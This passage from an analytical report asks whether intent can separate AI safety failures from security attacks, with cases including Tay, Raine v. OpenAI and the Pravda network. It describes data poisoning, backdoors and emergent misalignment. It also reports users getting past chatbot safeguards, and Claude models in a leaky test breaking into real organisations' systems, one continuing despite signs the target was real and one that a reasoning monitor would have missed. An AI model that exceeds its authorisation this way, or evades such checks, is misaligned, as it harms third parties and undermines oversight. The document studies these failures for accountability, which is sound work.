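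*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training data presented the insecure code as educational, so the code's apparent purpose mattered. But the text was the model's only evidence of that purpose. A saboteur could add an educational explanation, and an honest programmer who didn't notice the security holes would have no reason to add one.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They found that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Subtle errors are also harder to notice when checking data, and they look more like honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues list poor data quality and deliberate poisoning as separate ways the problem could arise in practice.

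Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong, so a few honest mistakes in a dataset would probably not have this effect. These shares cannot be compared directly with the 250 documents, because the team kept the dataset size fixed and tested for broad misbehaviour rather than a response to a trigger. A few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code.

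Later studies found the effect in other models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the effect also varies widely from question to question. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* uses training data attribution, which estimates how much particular examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Attribution could lead an engineer to the responsible documents, but finding out why somebody wrote them would take other evidence.

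Researchers made most of the data behind this evidence wrong on purpose, so it shows that flawed data can have these effects but not how often ordinary carelessness causes them. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless data written by people, it became only mildly misaligned and somewhat incoherent.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network shows how hard it can be to attribute an error even when the source is openly partisan. Its roughly 150 websites spread pro-Kremlin material and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report in the AI Incident Database from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network copies its content from others, including Russian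 state media, and that the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

People call this tactic "LLM grooming". It doesn't have to involve poisoning, because a chatbot can find an article through a web search without having trained on it. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard report it quotes refers to "retrieved data".

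The rival explanation is a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published very little. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may cite Pravda because it finds nothing better. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions each, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four supported a false claim and used a Pravda link as evidence for it.

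Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming worked well, Pravda links should appear in answers to many kinds of question. The links appeared only when the questions were very specific.

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| 5 specific questions from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| 3 about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| 5 about obscure claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

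This is reasonable evidence that data voids matter, though 13 questions is a small sample. It is weaker evidence about grooming, because propaganda would be most likely to succeed where few other sources cover the subject. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles could fill many voids without targeting them.

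The links are also an imperfect guide to where the false claims came from. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but Copilot gave nearly all the Pravda links. Gemini might have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or made them up.

The gap between 33% and 5% has several possible causes. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. A UTS commentary (2025) sided with them after ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's claims in an informal test. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, has since restated its conclusion, and defines grooming as publishing dubious content on a large scale so that AI systems retrieve and use it. By this definition, an article that fills a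 data void can be successful grooming.

The two explanations are therefore compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research which found that hostile states may be trying to influence chatbots by targeting data voids, topics on which little reliable information exists. Such a campaign supplies false material, and it works because chatbots have little else to draw on.

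People who mean no harm can also pass the claims on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. A Wikipedia editor may have added such a link in good faith. If a model then trains on the article, a false claim that someone spread deliberately reaches the model through an honest mistake.

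### What checks on data can establish

Defences give a stronger case for treating poisoning as a separate problem. In their 2024 paper on risk management, Qi and colleagues define data integrity as the absence of unauthorised alteration. A publisher can protect it by signing a dataset, using a secret key to produce a code that matches only that data. Anyone who downloads the data can then check whether it has changed. The secret key is needed only because of attackers, as with Lin and colleagues' messages on a noisy line.

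But a signature does not show that the data was right when the publisher signed it. A scanning error made before signing would still pass the check. So would poison that was in the data from the start, as it would be in the attack Souly and colleagues describe. Pravda, for example, could put valid signatures on its own articles.

Provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from and who has handled it, help with both attacks and accidents. If mislabeled photos all came from one batch, the developer could remove the batch and look for a software error. If they came from a dozen accounts opened on the same day, an attack would be more likely. The records are weaker evidence when an attacker has used old accounts or edited a trusted website.

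Hidden triggers are another reason to treat attacks separately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that work only for someone with a secret key, whereas anyone might exploit a naturally occurring weakness. Such a backdoor is very unlikely to arise by accident, yet the model containing it looks exactly like an ordinary one. However, planting it requires control over how the model is trained, which someone who only plants web pages doesn't have.

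Triggers without a secret key can arise naturally, as the tennis ball and the antlers show. But ordinary photos contain an obvious connection between those objects and the answers they cause. Three unrelated words that switch off a chatbot's refusals would be much harder to explain by chance. Finding such a trigger would give an engineer good reason to suspect an attacker, but finding only that the refusals had become weaker would not.

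## Whether intent can be established, and who answers for the harm

Suppose a company's AI agent pays an invoice into the wrong bank account. If a criminal hid an instruction in the invoice, the security team should preserve the evidence, look for similar invoices and call the police. If the agent misread a number, its developers should find out why and how often that happens. The company also has to decide whether to report fraud or an error, and whether to seek the money from the criminal, from the developer or not at all. If the line is drawn at intent, all these decisions depend on whether someone meant to cause the harm, which the company may not know on the first day and may never find out.

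### When a user gets past the safeguards

Someone who sues for negligence in the United States generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In their 2024 paper on risk management, Qi and colleagues compare two AI companies. The first builds no safeguards, and its model causes real harm, so a court could find the company liable. The second follows best practice, but users attack and defeat its safeguards, then use the model to cause harm. The users' actions may break the causal link between the company and the harm.

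The argument assumes that a best practice exists. Qi and colleagues note that a developer can point out that the industry has not settled on one for stopping attacks on language models, which again shifts liability away from the developer. They quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who wrote in 2020 that it was "unclear what a reasonableness standard should or would look like" for the operational security of AI.

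Developers benefit when the whole industry is bad at stopping jailbreaks, because it is then harder to show that one company was careless. That advantage may be shrinking now that people can compare companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI found that some leading models' safeguards held while others were broken for under $300, which gave claimants some evidence that better protection was feasible.

A deliberate act by someone else doesn't always break the causal link. American courts have sometimes held landlords liable for intruders' crimes that the landlords could have foreseen and did too little to prevent. A developer that knows people will try to jailbreak its model is in a somewhat similar position. Still, a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to describe a failure as an attack, and it often holds most of the evidence.

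### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day Tay was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. Peter Lee, a senior executive at the company's research division, blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability. By that account, the episode was a security incident. But Lee also admitted to a critical oversight and took responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility.

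The opposing view is that Microsoft should have expected this, because anyone familiar with Twitter could have predicted that some people would feed insults to a chatbot that learned from strangers' messages, just to see what happened. Qi and colleagues place Tay in a grey area between attack and accident, where casual users enter adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement.

The two accounts are compatible, since people can coordinate a prank. Some users probably set out to make Tay say terrible things, while others may have typed just one rude message. Nobody could have established all their motives, but Microsoft didn't need to, because it had to stop Tay from repeating abuse whether the abuse came from an organised group or from bored teenagers.

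Guide 51's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" might cover what users did to Tay. ISO 21448's definition would be less helpful because it excludes use that is meant to cause harm, so an engineer applying it to Tay would still have to ask whether the users meant to cause harm.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people close to him and coached him towards suicide. They also argue that OpenAI could have stopped such conversations, as it does when users ask for copyrighted material.

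The legal news service MLex lists claims including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. None of these requires the family to prove that OpenAI meant any harm, and a product can be defective even if its makers had good intentions.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had repeatedly bypassed its safeguards, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025). PC Gamer quotes a passage that attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. OpenAI submitted the chat logs under seal,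 so the public cannot check either side's reading of them.

The company's answer resembles Qi and colleagues' second example, in which a user defeats the safeguards and so breaks the link between the developer and the harm. But separating safety from security by intent doesn't fit this case well. A teenager in distress who rewords a question after a refusal does so deliberately, but is not an attacker in the way that a fraudster is. And if every intended harm counted as a security matter, all suicides involving a chatbot would be security incidents. Nobody seems to want that, and MLCommons includes suicide and self-harm among the hazards in its safety test.

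California's standard jury instructions on defective products treat misuse as a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms may forbid a use that the company could easily have predicted. The company had also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, which makes it harder to blame a failure in such a conversation on the user alone.

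Those instructions apply only if ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI argues that it is a service. eDiscovery Today (2026) notes that in a related case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, the court allowed the chatbot to be treated as a product because the claims concerned its design. If OpenAI won this point, the Raines could not rely on product liability law and would depend more on proving negligence. The court would then have to decide what reasonable care means for a chatbot, which is close to the question that Selbst found unanswered.

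A San Francisco judge has since coordinated the case with other lawsuits, about a dozen in all, according to the February 2026 order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees them, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, and that whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still undecided.

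### Break-ins without a human attacker

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' computers although no person had meant them to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests in which Claude models had to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and the models entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

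For the owners, these were security breaches. In the most serious incident, the models obtained passwords or similar credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The two owners that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed anything. An owner who had found the intrusion first would probably have looked for a criminal.

But no criminal was behind the break-in. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had asked the models to attack a made-up target, and no one at either company wanted them to enter a real one. If only human intentions count, the same break-in was a security incident for the real target's owners and a safety incident for the developer.

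In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models arguably had good reason to think that everything was simulated. In September, it published a fuller assessment and withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

The later assessment relied partly on resampling, which means restarting a model from some point in the record, often with altered evidence, to see whether it acts differently.

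| Model | Its written reasoning about the target | What resampling showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was part of a simulation | Stronger signs that the target was real made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence made the model stop |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company that belonged to the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model go ahead significantly less often |
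| An internal research model | It was simulated, until the model concluded otherwise and stopped | In most reruns the model continued its attack |

Anthropic could rerun roughly the same situation with clearer cues for its models, which a court cannot do with a defendant. In that respect it had better evidence of intent than courts usually get, but the evidence still didn't settle what Mythos 5 had believed. Separate copies of the model given the same computer outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to identify them as coming from a real system. In follow-up questions, the model also more readily acknowledged possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. But analyses of its internal activity gave only weak signs that its statements differed from its internal state.

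Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the assigned task. Recklessness is hard to classify by intent because it is worse than an accident but falls short of an attack. In law, a reckless person typically knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, without necessarily wanting the harm.

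The three models might not belong in the same category. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as knowingly causing harm against the developers' intent. Opus 4.7 identified the target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised, so one could call its behaviour a mistake. This is harder to argue for Mythos 5, which kept going when the signs that the target was real became stronger.

Judging models by their stated reasons also caused a practical problem. Anthropic tested software that monitors a model's reasoning for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed what Mythos 5 did because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. The classifiers that normally guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse for hacking would have blocked all three original incidents, presumably because they look for hacking regardless of the reason given for it.

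Some people outside Anthropic put more weight on the failed containment. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's post for the security company Sophos, describes a similar break-out by OpenAI's models as more of a containment story than an attacker story. According to TechSpot, Anthropic itself referred to both a "failure of operational security" and models that are not "perfectly aligned". These explanations are compatible, since either a sealed test network or a more cautious model could have prevented the harm.

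A separate incident suggests that containment is not the whole explanation, because it did not involve a network connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

The Harvard computer scientist James Mickens, interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, found the companies' accounts of the incidents plausible but said the public couldn't fully verify them. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. That should help, but most companies whose chatbots give bad advice will not commission an investigation on this scale.

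### How incident databases record intent

People who collect reports of AI failures have to classify thousands of events or risks without investigations that could establish intent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, avoids this problem in its 2024 definition of an AI incident, which has no condition about intent. The definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, violations of rights, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A fatal crash therefore counts whether the AI system failed because of snow or sabotage.

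The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from published documents and codes each as intentional, unintentional or "other", which covers risks whose source does not clearly specify intent. In the first version, from 2024, a little over a third of the risks were intentional, a slightly larger share were unintentional, and roughly a quarter were "other". These are shares of the risks that people have written about, so they don't show how often attacks and accidents happen.

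*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts real incidents from the AI Incident Database by how the harm came about. It identifies three intentional mechanisms and three unintentional ones.

| Mechanism | Intended? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes, by the developer | An app for making fake nude images |
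| Misuse | Yes, by the user | Criminals using ChatGPT to write malware |
| Attack on an AI system | Yes, by the attacker | A jailbreak that gets instructions for a crime |
| AI failure | No | Face recognition that leads to a wrongful arrest |
| Failure of human oversight | No | Staff accepting a faulty program's accusations of exam cheating |
| Integration harm | No | A scheduling program that works as intended but makes employees' hours unpredictable |

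In a random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved AI failures. In another 48, or 24%, someone probably meant harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether a developer had built the system for that purpose or a user had misused an ordinary one. The distinction matters for prevention because a ban on harmful apps would do little about people who misuse legitimate ones.

The sample doesn't show how often it was unclear whether anyone meant harm. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard of obvious harm, and assumes that borderline cases were unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This rule is sensible for an outsider who cannot read a company's internal emails, but the report's conclusion that most incidents come from unintentional mechanisms depends partly on it. Some incidents also have several mechanisms, so an attack and a failure of oversight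 can both contribute to one harm.

Two of Hoffmann's examples show how fine the judgement can be. Online marketplaces have been accused of adjusting their search results to favour their own products, which counts as harm by design. Starbucks used a scheduling program that cut costs but left its staff with irregular hours and incomes. This counts as integration harm because the company is unlikely to have wanted to cause hardship. In both cases, a company allegedly used an algorithm to make more money at somebody else's expense. The distinction is still defensible because the marketplaces could gain only by taking sales from competitors, while Starbucks would have saved just as much if the irregular hours had caused its staff no hardship.

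The database also relies on journalists, who are more likely to report a striking misuse than a badly designed rota. Each mechanism's share of the entries is therefore a poor guide to how common it is.

### Acting before anyone knows why

Definitions of AI safety can still use intent to separate accidents from attacks, even when intent is uncertain. Juries regularly infer what defendants intended from what they did, and civil courts need only find that a claim is more likely true than not. Engineers can also act before intent is established. After an unexplained plane crash, investigators can look for a broken part while the police look for a bomb. Likewise, a company whose AI agent has sent money to a stranger can suspend the agent's access to the bank account before finding out whether anyone tricked the agent.

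This reply works well for the first response but less well for reports with short deadlines and for statistics, because somebody has to choose a category early and people may not correct it later. Anthropic publicly revised its explanation after rerunning its models many times. A hospital with a faulty chatbot would be more likely to keep the label the first engineer chose.

Organisations could instead sort failures by the harm they caused, whether the developer could have foreseen them, or who could have prevented them. The three cases give a rough test of these alternatives.

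| | Tay | Raine v. OpenAI | The Claude break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | An attack, a prank or both | Disputed | No human intent to enter real systems, and the models' own state is uncertain |
| Harm | Public abuse | A death, with its cause disputed | Unauthorised access to systems and data |
| Foreseeability | Foreseeable in general, if not in detail | For the courts to decide | Unclear before July 2026, obvious afterwards |
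| Who could have prevented it | Microsoft | Disputed | Anthropic, Irregular and, to some extent, the owners |

Harm is usually the easiest of these to establish quickly. It suits reporting rules, since a regulator wants to hear about a death whatever the cause. California's SB 53 partly works this way, though its categories also depend on how the harm came about. But sorting by harm alone would group a crash caused by snow with one caused by an attacker, and engineers would still have to work out which kind of repair to make. It would also leave some disputes unresolved. For example, OpenAI and the Raines agree that a terrible harm occurred but disagree about whether ChatGPT caused it.

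Foreseeability is closer to what courts already ask, and a developer can consider it before releasing anything. Under this test, Microsoft would have had to consider how Twitter users were likely to behave, without guessing at their motives. The drawback is that what counts as foreseeable changes with experience. After Tay, no developer could reasonably claim to be surprised when people feed abuse to a chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Any laboratory would find it hard to say that now. Hindsight also makes almost everything look predictable, so a court has to ask what the developer could have known at the time.

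Sorting failures by who can prevent them gives the clearest guidance on how to fix them. The approach has a long history in law and economics. Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should often fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. Hoffmann similarly separates harm by design from misuse because the first calls for measures aimed at developers and the second for measures aimed at users.

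Often several parties could have prevented the same harm. Anthropic could have checked the test network, told the models which systems were off limits, or read the logs sooner. Irregular could have checked the network too. The owners of the breached systems could have fixed the basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords, that some of the intrusions relied on. But it would be unfair to make the owners pay because of those weaknesses, since they had no part in the test and did not know it was happening.

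In its July report, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This approach helps ensure that repairs happen, because nobody waits for someone else to accept the blame. The statement is not an admission of legal liability, and a company facing 33 lawsuits would be much less likely to volunteer it. A company that hires an outside tester could settle part of the question of responsibility beforehand by specifying in the contract who must check that the test network is sealed.
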